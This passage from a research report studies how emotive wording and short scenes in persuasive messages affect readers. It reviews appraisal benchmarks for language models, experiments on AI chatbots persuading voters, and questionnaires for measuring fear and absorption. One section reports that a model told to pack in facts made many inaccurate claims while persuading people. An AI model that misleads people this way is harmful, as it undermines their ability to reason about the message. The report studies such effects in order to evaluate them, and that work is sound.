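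Alternatively, the annotators may have used stereotypes, such as the idea that frightened people are uncertain, which would increase agreement without making the ratings more accurate. The same study provides some support for this. The researchers also assigned appraisals by a fixed rule based only on the emotion, and a classifier trained on those labels did competitively when tested against the human annotations.

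### How newer models perform

In *CAREBench* (2026), Sun, Gross and colleagues compared six language models with human observers. They collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events from people in the United States and the United Kingdom, who also rated their own appraisals of the events and their emotions. For 500 of the accounts, five other people tried to infer these ratings from the text. The table compares the observers with the two strongest general-purpose models.

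| | Human observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in appraisal ratings (lower is better) | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| Naming negative emotions (F1, out of 1) | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 |
| Naming positive emotions (F1, out of 1) | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 |

On negative emotions, which matter most for a text like S, the models came closer than the observers to what the writers said they had felt. Part of the models' lead on appraisals may come from the error measure, which gives large mistakes extra weight and so favours ratings near the middle of the scale. Across the six models, the hardest appraisals were certainty, control and accountability (who is responsible). This is a weakness for detecting fear, because uncertainty and lack of control distinguish fear from other unpleasant emotions.

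Asking a model to reason about the appraisals first didn't help. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 its own written reasoning along with the account, its score for naming negative emotions fell by about 0.10, and Claude's fell by about 0.06. The models' reasoning tended to use exaggerated emotional language, which may have lowered the scores. Reasoning written by the person who lived through the event did improve the predicted appraisals.

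These accounts are in people's own words, so some of them probably name emotions. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) separates apparent emotions from hidden ones, and every model it tested did worse on the hidden ones. In Chinese, GPT-5 scored 66.9 for apparent emotions and 57.6 for hidden ones, and Claude scored 67.0 and 48.2. In English, no model scored above 38.3 for hidden emotions. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without saying what is wrong with it, and the colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labelled the emotion as grievance, but the benchmark's answer was aversion or dissatisfaction.

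That example shows how much a score can depend on the labels. An evaluator who only needs to know that the colleague is unhappy could accept either answer. The same problem affects *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), in which no model matched more than 40% of the emotions that writers said they felt. The test used many emotion words, some close in meaning, which probably lowered the scores.

### One analysis for each participant

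An event can produce different emotions in the people involved because they evaluate it differently. *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction* gives the example of a waiter who yells at the writer's mother, whose expression makes the staff look repulsed. The waiter is plausibly angry, the mother sad and the staff disgusted. The staff are reacting to the mother's expression, so her emotion is itself an event that they evaluate.

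To handle such cases, the researchers trained a model on 612 event descriptions, labelled separately for each participant's emotions and 22 appraisals, and tested it on another 108. They marked one participant at a time in the text and had the model predict that person's emotions and appraisals. Its average F1 score for emotions was 60, compared with 51 for a model that gave everyone the same answer. The largest gain, 20 points, was in recognising participants who felt no emotion. The correlation between predicted and human ratings of a participant's responsibility for the event rose from 0.31 to 0.68.

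Some improvement was inevitable, because a model that gives everyone the same answer must be wrong whenever people differ. An evaluator of persuasive text could easily make the same mistake. If a story has a calm burglar and a terrified child, one emotion label for the whole text would not show which of them the reader is likely to identify with.

### Text S as a series of appraisals

Text S has two explicit participants, the parent ("you") and the daughter. For the parent, the events suggest these appraisals:

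| Event | What the parent can infer | Likely appraisal |
|---|---|---|
| You get home at six | It is an ordinary evening | Familiar and certain |
| The back door is open | Someone has opened it | Unexpected, worth attention |
| The daughter's bag is on the stairs | She has been home | The open door may concern her |
| She does not answer | She can't hear, has gone out again or is in trouble | Uncertain, unpleasant, out of the parent's control and in need of action |

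By the last event, the parent's appraisals match the profile of fear in Hofmann and colleagues' data. The daughter's silence is meaningful only because the bag implies that she has been home, and matching words against a list can't capture that implication.

The daughter's emotion is unknown, so a careful analysis should leave it blank rather than guess that she is frightened. There may also be an intruder, whom the text never mentions. A method that marks participants in the text and analyses them one by one would miss the intruder, even though the possibility of one is the main reason for the parent's fear.

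Changing the appraisals should change the emotion, even if the wording stays plain. These variants are invented, and the emotions are what appraisal theory would lead one to expect, not results from readers:

| Change to text S | Appraisal that changes | Likely emotion of the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Add "You left it unlocked this morning" | The parent is responsible | Fear with guilt |
| Add "Then she comes in from the garden" | The outcome is certain and pleasant | Relief |
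| The daughter is at school and the television is gone | The loss is certain and someone else is responsible | Anger |

The first variant adds pressure on the parent without an emotion word or an accusation. The second is a sequence that Klinger also describes, in which someone fears an event, learns that it hasn't happened and feels relief. Klinger noted in 2023 that researchers still relied on trained models to learn such sequences from data, without representing the steps explicitly. The order of events matters in an advertisement. Text S stops while the outcome is still uncertain and then recommends an alarm. If the daughter came in from the garden first, the recommendation would reach a parent who had just learned that nothing was wrong.

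### From the character to the reader

The parent in text S doesn't know where the daughter is, but a parent reading the text may have their own daughter beside them. The reader has to decide whether the scene could happen in their home, a judgement close to perceived susceptibility. They may also evaluate the message itself, perhaps as an unpleasant sales trick. An analysis could therefore correctly infer the character's fear but miss the reader's annoyance.

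Greschner, Weber and Klinger (2025), in *Trust Me, I Can Convince You*, studied readers' own appraisals. They asked participants to imagine hearing a speaker present an argument at a town-hall meeting. Participants then reported their emotions, how convincing they found the argument and how they appraised it, including whether it had consequences for them and whether they tried to shut it out of their minds. Five participants judged each of the 800 arguments, which averaged 32 tokens, about the length of text S.

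Readers disagreed a great deal about each argument's main emotion, with a kappa of only 0.17 across the corpus. For one argument linking bottled water to diseases including cancer, five readers reported fear, trust, anger, guilt and surprise respectively. The reader who reported fear gave it 4 out of 5 for convincingness, and the others gave it 1 or 2. The researchers chose divisive topics and wanted to record differences between people, so the low agreement isn't a sign of careless annotation.

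Readers' fear had no detectable correlation with how convincing they found an argument. This is weak evidence about fear appeals, since fear was the main emotion in only 90 of about 4,000 responses. People who tried to shut an argument out of their minds found it less convincing, as one would expect if they were managing their fear instead of addressing the danger.

A label of "fear" also doesn't identify what the reader is afraid of. In the researchers' example, an argument for banning plastic bottles might make a bottle industry worker afraid of losing their job. This fear would make the argument less convincing because it is about the recommendation itself, whereas the fear in text S is about a danger the recommendation is supposed to prevent.

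Language models do poorly at predicting these individual reactions. In *Categorical Emotions or Appraisals*, Greschner, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave the arguments to mid-sized versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma. The models' predictions of readers' appraisals correlated with the real ones at about 0.10 on average. The correlation was about 0.31 for pleasantness, but slightly below zero for whether an argument had bad consequences for the reader.

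Part of the problem is that the models were given only the argument. Without information about the readers, they had no basis for predicting how different people would respond to it. When the researchers supplied each reader's actual appraisals, the correlation for Llama's predictions of convincingness rose from 0.27 to 0.42 and for Mistral's from 0.33 to 0.41, but Gemma's fell from 0.33 to 0.24. So appraisals can help explain why an argument convinces someone, but researchers may need to ask that person for them.

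Sun and colleagues gave four open-weight models the age, background and personality of human observers, but this didn't reliably bring the models' ratings closer to the observers'. The models were also little better than chance at identifying which appraisals people would disagree about. *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025) proposes predicting a distribution of appraisals across people instead of one score. For text S, this could mean estimating what share of parents would see the open door as a threat. The idea is sensible, but Sun and colleagues' results suggest that such estimates need checking against real readers.

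Culture adds to the uncertainty. Greschner and colleagues recruited only people living in the United Kingdom or Ireland, so neither their corpus nor *CAREBench* shows how people elsewhere would respond. Someone from a village where back doors stay open all summer might find nothing odd in the second sentence of text S.

A chatbot may have far more information about its reader than these models had. If a parent has already mentioned that their daughter walks home alone, an evaluator should include that part of the conversation when predicting the parent's reaction.

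### Familiar plots

A model might label text S as frightening because it resembles the start of many crime stories, without working out what the bag and the silence imply. Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, found signs of such shortcuts in four small models. They wrote 432 short scenarios with few emotion words, in which two people in a game show, a business deal or a relationship could each cooperate or betray the other. The models chose the emotion that appraisal theory predicts in 52% to 58% of cases, compared with about 17% for random guessing among the six options. But some models, notably Gemma, rated anger high whenever a scenario described unfairness, whatever the outcome. Information about who was accountable made little difference, although people use it to distinguish anger from guilt.

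The correct answers in this test came from theory, not human readers, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable. There is also evidence that models do more than match plots. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models represent appraisals internally and that changing these representations changes the emotion they infer. For example, strengthening the representation that a person caused an event shifted the answer from sadness to guilt, as the theory predicts.

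An evaluator could test for plot matching by keeping the familiar opening and adding a sentence that changes its meaning. Suppose text S continued, "There are twenty pairs of shoes in the hall, and it is your birthday." Most people would suspect a surprise party. A model that still predicted strong fear would probably be matching the text to the burglary plot.

The opposite test needs a threat that doesn't follow a familiar plot, such as "The children went to bed early with headaches. Someone has unplugged the carbon monoxide detector to charge a phone." This should alarm anyone who knows that carbon monoxide poisoning causes headaches. People who don't know this would stay calm, so the evaluator would have to compare the model's answer with both groups' reactions.

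## Experiments that separate the situation from the wording

Texts W and S differ in both situation and wording, so comparing their readers wouldn't show which had affected them. The texts also make different claims, since only text W praises the alarm. An experimenter can separate the effects of situation and wording by writing four texts, one for each combination of scene or no scene and plain or emotive wording, and giving each reader one at random. None of the experiments described below uses this full design. The largest suggest that language models persuade people more with facts than with stories, but they didn't test whether adding a scene to the same facts makes them more persuasive.

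### Four versions of one message

These versions of the alarm message are invented. Each one ends with "Fit a monitored alarm."

| | Plain wording | Emotive wording |
|---|---|---|
| No scene | Some burglaries happen in the early evening. Burglars may enter by the back door, and a child may be at home alone. | Some burglaries happen in the early evening. Terrifyingly, burglars may enter by the back door, and a precious child may, horribly, be at home alone. |
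| Scene | You get home at six. The back door is open. Your daughter's bag is on the stairs and she does not answer. | You get home at six. Terrifyingly, the back door is open. Your precious daughter's bag is on the stairs and, horribly, she does not answer. |

The plain scene is text S. Text N wouldn't work as the plain statement because it explains how an alarm works and doesn't mention burglary. With the last line included, both plain texts have 26 words. Both emotive texts add the same three words, for a total of 29 each, so the wording changes by the same amount in each row. Readers should also believe that all four texts come from the same source, because they may trust a crime-prevention charity more than a company that sells alarms.

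Suppose that readers then rate how likely they are to fit an alarm, from 0 to 100, with these average results (also invented):

| | Plain wording | Emotive wording |
|---|---|---|
| No scene | 40 | 43 |
| Scene | 48 | 46 |

The most important quantity for an evaluator is the average for the plain scene minus the average for the plain statement, here 48 − 40 = 8 points. It estimates how much a scene persuades when the text has no emotive wording for a tool to detect.

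The interaction is the scene's effect in emotive wording minus its effect in plain wording:

(46 − 43) − (48 − 40) = −5

In this example, the emotive words make the statement slightly more persuasive and the scene slightly less persuasive. If the interaction were zero, the scene would add the same amount with either wording. A negative interaction is plausible because Frey and Eagly found that vivid wording can distract people from a message. Averaging the scene's effect over both wordings would give 5.5 points, which understates its effect in plain text.

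Holding the facts constant is harder than holding the length constant. The two statements mention burglars, whereas the scenes only suggest one. An experimenter could open all four texts with the same sentence about burglars and back doors, and use the remaining words for either a scene or neutral detail. But a scene consists of facts about particular people, so it can't convey exactly the same information as a general statement. A realistic aim is to hold constant what readers learn from the texts about burglary and alarms in general.

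A scene also addresses the reader as "you" and depicts their home, and either feature might persuade people even if the scene contained no danger. The version in which the back door is locked and the daughter is doing her homework keeps both features and removes the threat. Adding it as a fifth text would show how much of the 8 points comes from the threatening events and how much comes from putting the reader in a scene.

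### Checking the texts

The experimenter should run a treatment check before recruiting readers. A lexicon can check the wording, and here it would probably find negative words, such as "burglaries" and "alone", in the plain statement but not in the plain scene. If the scene still persuaded more people than the statement, negative vocabulary couldn't be the reason, but if it persuaded fewer, the result would be harder to interpret.

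People who aren't in the main experiment could say whether each text describes particular events, list the claims it makes, and rate how natural it sounds, which a lexicon can't do. Asking them how emotional the words are is less useful, because someone who finds the scene frightening may call its words emotional too.

The experiment also needs many texts in each cell. With only one, the emotive scene might do badly because of a single awkward sentence, such as "Terrifyingly, the back door is open." Recruiting more readers wouldn't help, because it would only show more precisely how that one text performs.

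A simple formula shows the problem. Suppose each reader sees one text, and the experimenter writes matched versions for k different topics, such as smoke detectors, cycle helmets and pensions. If n people read plain scenes and n people read plain statements, the standard error of the scene's average effect, in standard deviations of the outcome, is roughly

√(2/n + τ²/k),

where τ is how much the true effect varies from topic to topic. Take n = 392 and τ = 0.2. With one topic, the standard error is 0.21, so an average effect of 0.2 would be indistinguishable from zero. With 20 topics, it falls to 0.08. Even with unlimited readers, one topic would leave it at 0.2.

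An experiment with 20 topics in four versions each needs 80 texts, which used to be a lot of work to write. Argyle, Busby and colleagues argue in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that language models remove many of the practical obstacles to this kind of research. But a model asked to change one feature of a text often changes others too, so its texts need at least as much checking as a person's.

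### How many readers

For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% power). For an effect of 0.2, close to the average that Rahmani and colleagues found for stories on film, television and radio, this gives 392 people per group, or 784 in total.

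The interaction combines four averages instead of two, which doubles the variance. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 therefore takes about 784 people per cell, or 3,136 in total. Even that size is optimistic, because if the scene's effect in plain wording is 0.2, emotive words would have to cancel it completely to produce an interaction of −0.2. If they only halved it, the interaction would be −0.1, and the experiment would need 3,136 people per cell, or more than 12,500 in total.

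It therefore makes sense to plan the experiment around the main quantity and treat the interaction as a secondary result, unless the budget is large. Asking people about alarms before they read anything can also reduce the number of participants needed. If their earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts that number from 392 to 200 per group. But the early question may alert people to the purpose of the experiment.

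All these figures assume the effect is the same for every topic. With 20 topics and the variation assumed above, 392 readers per group would give about 66% power, not 80%.

### Loaded words, imagery and stories

The closest existing experiment compared emotive wording with added scenes. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) started with short arguments containing a known logical fallacy, such as the claim that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. They asked language models to make each argument more emotional in one of four ways, without changing its reasoning.

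Two of the strategies changed only word choice. "Loaded words" have strong positive or negative connotations, and "vivid language" is descriptive, sensory or emotionally charged. The other two added a sentence that either painted a mental picture ("imagery") or told a personal anecdote ("storytelling").

Chen and colleagues first tested eight models and had people check a sample of the rewritten arguments. Rewrites that used vivid language kept the original reasoning in only 74% of cases, so the researchers dropped that technique. Three people then judged each of 200 original arguments and 800 rewritten ones from the four best models. They chose which of five fallacies the argument contained, if any, rated how convincing it was, and named the emotion they felt most strongly.

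In the table, the added length and the share with unchanged reasoning come from the first round. The fallacy score is an F1 out of 1. Convincingness is measured in standard deviations from each person's average rating.

| Version | Words added | Reasoning unchanged | Fallacy score | Convincingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.563 | −0.03 |
| Loaded words | 4.5 | 87% | 0.473 | −0.07 |
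| Vivid language | 8.6 | 74% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Imagery | 19.8 | 99% | 0.505 | 0.01 |
| Storytelling | 24.5 | 94% | 0.468 | 0.10 |

All three strategies made fallacies harder to identify, by about 14.5% on average. This is especially relevant to manipulation because a person who can no longer spot a bad argument is reasoning less well. Chen and colleagues call loaded words the most harmful strategy, which is true for three of the four models, but average fallacy identification was marginally lower with storytelling. Storytelling was also the only strategy that made the arguments noticeably more convincing.

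The experiment doesn't quite show that a scene impairs reasoning as much as emotive wording does, because the added sentences weren't free of emotive words. Chen and colleagues told the models not to use emotionally charged words in them, but the published example of imagery mentions "joy" and "pure delight", and the example of storytelling has a "thrilling adventure". The checks covered reasoning, coherence, length and emotional appeal. Comparing the added sentences with a lexicon of emotive words would have shown how often the models ignored the instruction.

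Some anecdotes also add evidence. In the storytelling example, a speaker who believes in the paranormal describes exploring a supposedly haunted hotel with friends and coming back with proof. A reader who finds this version more convincing may be responding to the extra evidence, even though it is poor, rather than to the story.

Stories also added more than five times as many words as loaded words did. Chen and colleagues checked whether longer texts made fallacies harder to find, but people's scores fell less when a model added more words (a correlation of 0.62). They suggest that an added sentence leaves the faulty argument intact and easy to see, whereas loaded words are scattered through it.

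The correlation doesn't settle the matter because it comes from only about eight groups of arguments, sorted by added length. The shortest additions were also mostly loaded words, so the effects of length and strategy are hard to separate. A better control would be the original argument plus a neutral sentence of 20 to 25 words, for example about what ferrets eat.

The convincingness results are also small, and 59% of ratings were the lowest possible, "not convincing at all". According to *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, making people view a message more positively doesn't always change their attitudes.

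People who felt fear were worse at identifying fallacies than people who felt nothing (0.283 against 0.437), and they found the arguments more convincing. This is only weak evidence that fear impairs reasoning, because fear was the rarest emotion in the study and people weren't randomly assigned to feel it. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who misses the flaw in a frightening argument has more reason to be frightened by it.

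### What a lexicon check can establish

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) used lexicons to check their texts. They use "narrative" to mean an explanation in prose, not a story, so the experiment tests persuasive wording and has no scenes.

In one experiment, 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. A quarter saw only the prediction. The others also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral style, a persuasive style, or a style of "propaganda and logical fallacies".

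The style of explanation didn't significantly affect how often people were right. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, and the persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect. The propaganda style didn't significantly increase reliance. An exploratory analysis suggests that more reliance didn't improve accuracy because explanations led people to follow wrong predictions at least as much as right ones.

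With 80 people per style, the experiment had 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations between two styles, so it could easily have missed a difference of 0.2. The result is therefore good evidence against a large effect of persuasive wording on accuracy, but not against a modest one.

Marusich and colleagues compared the explanations' length and reading difficulty, then scored them with an NRC emotion lexicon, the sentiment tools VADER and TextBlob, and two classifiers trained to recognise persuasive language. These checks could show that the styles differed in emotional vocabulary and in how persuasive they sounded, but were similar in length and difficulty. That rules out some mundane reasons for the results, such as one group having much more to read.

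The checks couldn't establish that the explanations gave the same reasons. In one published example, the student's parents had both finished high school but gone no further. The neutral explanation doesn't mention this. The persuasive one presents it as an obstacle the student is overcoming, while the propaganda one presents it as a sign that the family values education, a reversal that a word list can't detect.

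The checks also couldn't show that readers would find the explanations persuasive, because a classifier that recognises persuasive language may give a high score to a text that people find ridiculous. Marusich and colleagues suggest that something like this happened with the propaganda style, since reliance seemed to decline there. They also acknowledge that the style's exaggerated language meant they hadn't varied persuasiveness alone.

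### Evidence that facts persuade more than stories

Two sets of experiments on politics give the strongest reason to doubt that stories matter much. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade people in the UK on 707 political issues. With 76,977 participants, the study could detect very small differences.

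Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The storytelling prompt asked for personal experiences and compelling narratives, and the information prompt asked for plenty of facts and evidence. Among the others, one asked the model to appeal to the person's moral values, and another asked it to draw out the person's views before arguing.

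The basic prompt moved people's opinions by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The information prompt added 2.29 points to that. The next best of the eight prompts added 1.37, so the information prompt beat storytelling by at least 0.9 points. Appealing to moral values and drawing out people's views both did worse than the basic prompt.

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more people, and each extra claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

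The number of claims may not fully explain why the information prompt was more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the prompts but not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for facts probably also makes replies longer, more specific and more confident. Across prompts, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, with a wide interval of 0.05 to 0.99. The information prompt's advantage is still secure, because the prompts were randomly assigned.

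With the information prompt, only 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. A person who changes their mind because of a long list of half-true claims may have been manipulated without any story or emotional appeal.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested the importance of facts more directly by removing them. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they had models argue for one of two leading candidates. The standard prompt asked for a fact-based approach, while another banned facts but still asked for analogies, metaphors and a "powerful narrative". The table shows how far people moved towards the model's candidate on a 100-point scale.

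| Model's candidate | Standard prompt | Facts banned |
|---|---|---|
| Carney (Canada) | 4.55 | 2.01 |
| Poilievre (Canada) | 5.15 | 2.51 |
| Trzaskowski (Poland) | 5.24 | 1.90 |
| Nawrocki (Poland) | 5.17 | 0.40 |

According to Science in Poland, the ban on using facts reduced the overall effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Without facts, the model arguing for Nawrocki had no detectable effect on people overall, but it moved his supporters 3.29 points towards the other candidate.

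Banning facts also reduced the estimated effect on voting intentions in all four cases, but the reduction was statistically significant only for Poilievre. Whether someone intends to vote for a candidate is a yes-or-no answer, which makes small changes harder to detect.

In the Polish experiment, Lin and colleagues also gave some models a shorter prompt with no advice on how to persuade. These models used much the same strategies as those with the standard prompt, except for storytelling, which only the standard prompt encouraged. With the standard prompt, the estimated gap between people who talked to models supporting opposite candidates was 9.9 points. With the shorter prompt, the estimated gap was 1.8 points smaller, and the interval for the difference ran from 6.3 points smaller to 2.7 points larger. So storytelling may have contributed anywhere from nothing to more than half of the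 9.9-point gap.

### What the political experiments leave open

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that the most persuasive bots don't need to tell the best story. That's a fair summary of these experiments, which make it unlikely that stories are the main way the models of 2024 and 2025 changed political opinions, or that telling a model to use stories is the best way to make it persuasive. An evaluator who looked only for frightening scenes would therefore miss much of what makes these models persuasive.

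But neither set of experiments measured the main quantity, the effect of a plain scene compared with a plain statement of the same facts. Hackenburg and colleagues' prompts changed both how much information people received and how the model presented it. If the storytelling conversations contained fewer facts, as seems likely, their results combine any benefit of the stories with the disadvantage of less information.

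Lin and colleagues told the model not to use facts, rational argument, counterevidence or critical thinking, and to "keep it general". Good scenes are specific, and a model that has to keep things general can't easily describe a particular nurse on a particular ward who has to turn a patient away. The prompt may therefore have removed the best stories along with the facts. The drop in persuasion shows that facts and reasons matter, but scenes may matter too.

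Facts and scenes also overlap. "In March, a burglar came in through a back door on your street while a girl was upstairs" is a checkable claim, so Hackenburg and colleagues' method would count it as information, but it is also a plain scene much like text S. Some of the information that persuaded people may have described events like this one.

The storytelling prompt may have been a weak test as well. It asked models to share personal experiences, which most people know models don't have. Participants in the study by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and this may have made them more suspicious of a touching anecdote than of a statistic. Newer models may also write better stories.

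Finally, both sets of experiments concern politics, where people may expect reasons and already hold opinions. Deciding whether to buy an alarm after reading about one's own daughter differs from forming a political opinion. The meta-analysis that found statistics better at changing attitudes and narratives better at changing intentions gives some reason to think the balance could shift, but political experiments alone can't establish whether it does.

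An experiment could test this by keeping the wording plain and varying the scene and the facts independently. Some readers would get text S with three accurate facts, such as the local burglary rate, how often burglars use the back door, and how much an alarm reduces the risk. Others would get the facts without the scene, the scene without the facts, or neither, with neutral sentences added to keep the length equal. If the facts account for nearly all the persuasion, adding the scene to them should make little difference. If the scene helps mainly when the facts are missing, that would fit Krause and Rucker's finding that stories are most useful when the facts are weak. Evaluators would then have a reason to look most closely at scenes that come without facts.

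## Measuring the reader's response

An experiment can show that a scene made people want an alarm more without showing why. Text S might have frightened them, absorbed them, made a burglary seem more likely or kept them from thinking of objections, and each of these effects needs its own measure. For a message this short, direct questions about fear and beliefs are probably the most useful measures. The standard questionnaire on absorption works well for stories of several hundred words, but it needs adapting for a few sentences or a chat. All of these measures are most informative when readers of a closely matched text answer the same questions.

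### Questionnaires about absorption

Green and Brock's Transportation Scale consists of 15 statements, which readers rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). Eleven are general, such as those about whether readers could easily picture the events and whether their minds wandered. The other four are about how vividly readers pictured particular characters, so researchers rewrite them for each story. High ratings on three of the statements, including the one about a wandering mind, indicate low absorption, so researchers reverse those ratings (a 2 becomes a 6) before adding up all 15.

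In a sample of 274 students, the scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.76, which is acceptable for research. Alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of related questions, so it doesn't show whether these questions measure absorption. Some evidence that they do comes from other questionnaires. As Green and Brock had expected, scores correlated modestly with a general tendency to become absorbed in experiences (0.24) and hardly at all with enjoyment of thinking (0.09).

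Appel, Gnambs and colleagues cut the 15-statement scale to six in *The Transportation Scale* (2015), mostly by keeping the statements most closely related to what all 15 have in common. The short form's alpha was between 0.77 and 0.88 for four texts, and its scores typically correlated at 0.94 with those of the full scale. That correlation overstates how well the short form matches the full scale, because both scores came from the same answers and the full scale includes all six statements.

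Another experiment, with 301 people, is a better test because each person answered only one of the two forms. Scores on both forms changed similarly when the researchers shuffled the sections of a story, although shuffling clearly lowered absorption in only one of the two stories. The short form gave higher scores overall (5.17 against 4.52 on the 7-point scale), perhaps because it omits statements that few readers would agree with, such as one saying that the events had changed their lives. An evaluator therefore shouldn't compare a short-form score with a published average from the full scale.

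The texts in these studies had 421 to 1,107 words, and text S has 26. Some of the six statements fit it badly:

| The short form asks whether the reader ... | Difficulty with text S |
|---|---|
| could picture themselves in the scene | The text already puts "you" in it |
| was mentally involved while reading | Reading takes only a few seconds |
| wanted to learn how it ended | It stops before the outcome |
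| was affected emotionally | The answer doesn't identify the emotion |
| had a vivid image of one main character | That character is the reader |
| had a vivid image of another main character | The daughter never appears |

For stories with one character, Appel and colleagues suggest replacing a statement about a character with one about a vivid image of the setting, which would suit text S better.

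A chat differs even more from the stories these statements were written for. *Measuring Narrative Transportation* (2015) gave 125 people the same story in writing or on film. The statements measured a single thing for the written version but split into four groups for the film, and many viewers were puzzled by questions about imagining what they had just seen. Chat users might also be puzzled by a question about how "the narrative" ended. An evaluator could ask about "the situation the assistant described" instead, but would need to check again that the statements measure a single thing. One score for a whole conversation could also hide a gripping scene in a single reply.

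### Fear, threat and efficacy

Fear is an emotion, whereas perceived threat and perceived efficacy are beliefs, but some questionnaires have mixed them. The National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020), which reviews ways to measure how serious people think a danger is, describes a 1984 scale about breast cancer. Eight of the scale's 12 statements concern consequences, such as losing financial security, and the other four concern fear, such as a faster heartbeat when thinking about the disease. The scale's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer its items, was still 0.78, so consistent answers don't guarantee that a scale measures only one thing.

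Witte's severity measure avoids this problem. Its three statements are that the threat is severe, that it is serious and that it is significant. Its alpha was 0.90 among 179 women at an American university, but consistent answers would be expected from such close synonyms. According to the review, the measure's weaknesses are that the statements don't cover how serious the threat would be for the person answering and don't specify what that person does about it.

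The second weakness could badly mislead an evaluator of text S. A reader who decides to buy an alarm may then feel safer and rate burglary as less of a threat. The message would have worked, but the questionnaire would suggest that it had failed to convey the danger. Adding "if you did not have an alarm" to the question should largely prevent this. These questions, written here for the alarm texts, include that condition:

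| Response | Question |
|---|---|
| Felt fear | How afraid did you feel while reading? |
| Severity | If you had no alarm and someone broke in, how serious would it be for you? |
| Susceptibility | If you had no alarm, how likely is a break-in at your home in the next year? |
| Response efficacy | How likely would it be with a monitored alarm? |
| Self-efficacy | How confident are you that you could pay for an alarm and get it fitted? |

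Suppose one reader rates their fear at 8 out of 10 and the likelihood of a burglary at 2, while another gives 2 and 8. Averaging the ratings would give both readers a 5, even though the scene frightened the first without convincing them that a burglary was likely, while the second came to expect one with little fear. According to the National Cancer Institute, Leventhal separated fear from beliefs because beliefs about severity seemed to be related to behaviour and emotional arousal didn't.

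Asking readers how likely a burglary is with and without an alarm gives a simple measure of response efficacy. Someone who answers 20% without an alarm and 5% with one thinks the alarm would remove three-quarters of the risk. An evaluator can also compare these answers with real burglary figures. The answers don't capture any belief that an alarm makes a break-in less harmful, for instance by bringing help sooner, so it is still worth asking directly whether alarms work.

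### Listing thoughts

Researchers usually measure counterarguing by asking people to write down every thought they had while reading. Coders who don't know which version each person read then label each thought as favourable, unfavourable or neutral towards the message, and count the unfavourable ones. Green and Brock explain that this works well for an essay in favour of final exams, because people write things like "Senior exams are a bad idea".

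Readers of Green and Brock's murder story mostly listed emotional reactions. In a later experiment, they counted the story elements each reader mentioned, and two coders agreed on 95% of the thoughts. But this count measures how much readers attended to the story, not whether they resisted it.

Text S falls between an essay and a story, so coders would need to record what each objection is about. These invented thoughts show why:

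| Thought | Code |
|---|---|
| "Those alarms go off whenever a cat walks past." | Objection to the product |
| "They're trying to scare me into buying something." | Objection to the message |
| "She's probably just got her headphones on." | Doubt about the danger |
| "Why is that parent standing there? Call the police!" | Criticism of a character |
| "I should check our back door tonight." | Accepts the danger, silent on the alarm |

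Only the first three are counterarguments. If coders counted every negative remark, the most absorbed readers could appear the most resistant, because they might be shouting at the parent.

Listing thoughts can also change what people think. *When less is more and more is less* (Walter and Cohen) reports two experiments, with 392 and 210 participants, that varied the instructions for listing thoughts after a testimonial in favour of physician-assisted suicide. Among people who don't particularly enjoy effortful thinking, coming up with many counterarguments (seven) made the testimonial less persuasive. But someone who struggles to find a seventh objection may instead conclude that the case is strong. Evaluators should therefore measure beliefs before asking people to list their thoughts, and shouldn't require a particular number.

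Green and Brock had readers circle "false notes", which avoids some of the coding and shows which words a reader objected to. They suggest readers could also circle "true notes", passages they found especially compelling. In text S, this might show whether the open door or the silent daughter had more effect, although readers would be judging from memory.

### Measuring while the message unfolds

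A questionnaire given afterwards records one overall judgement, which may depend mostly on the ending. Shanahan, Reinhold and colleagues (2019), in *Characters matter*, measured responses continuously. In three flood-prone towns in Montana, 90 people listened to eight recorded messages about flooding, each 41 to 99 seconds long. Each person held a dial that ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50. They turned it up when they liked what they heard and down when they didn't, and a device recorded every dial's position once a second.

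Two messages only defined flooding and stated the risk. The other six added a story that cast the listeners as heroes who prepare, as victims, or as victims who become heroes. The three kinds of story produced similar dial readings until the last segment, in which the characters act. In that segment, the readings rose for both kinds of hero and fell slightly for the victims. A single rating at the end couldn't have shown that the responses diverged only in the last segment.

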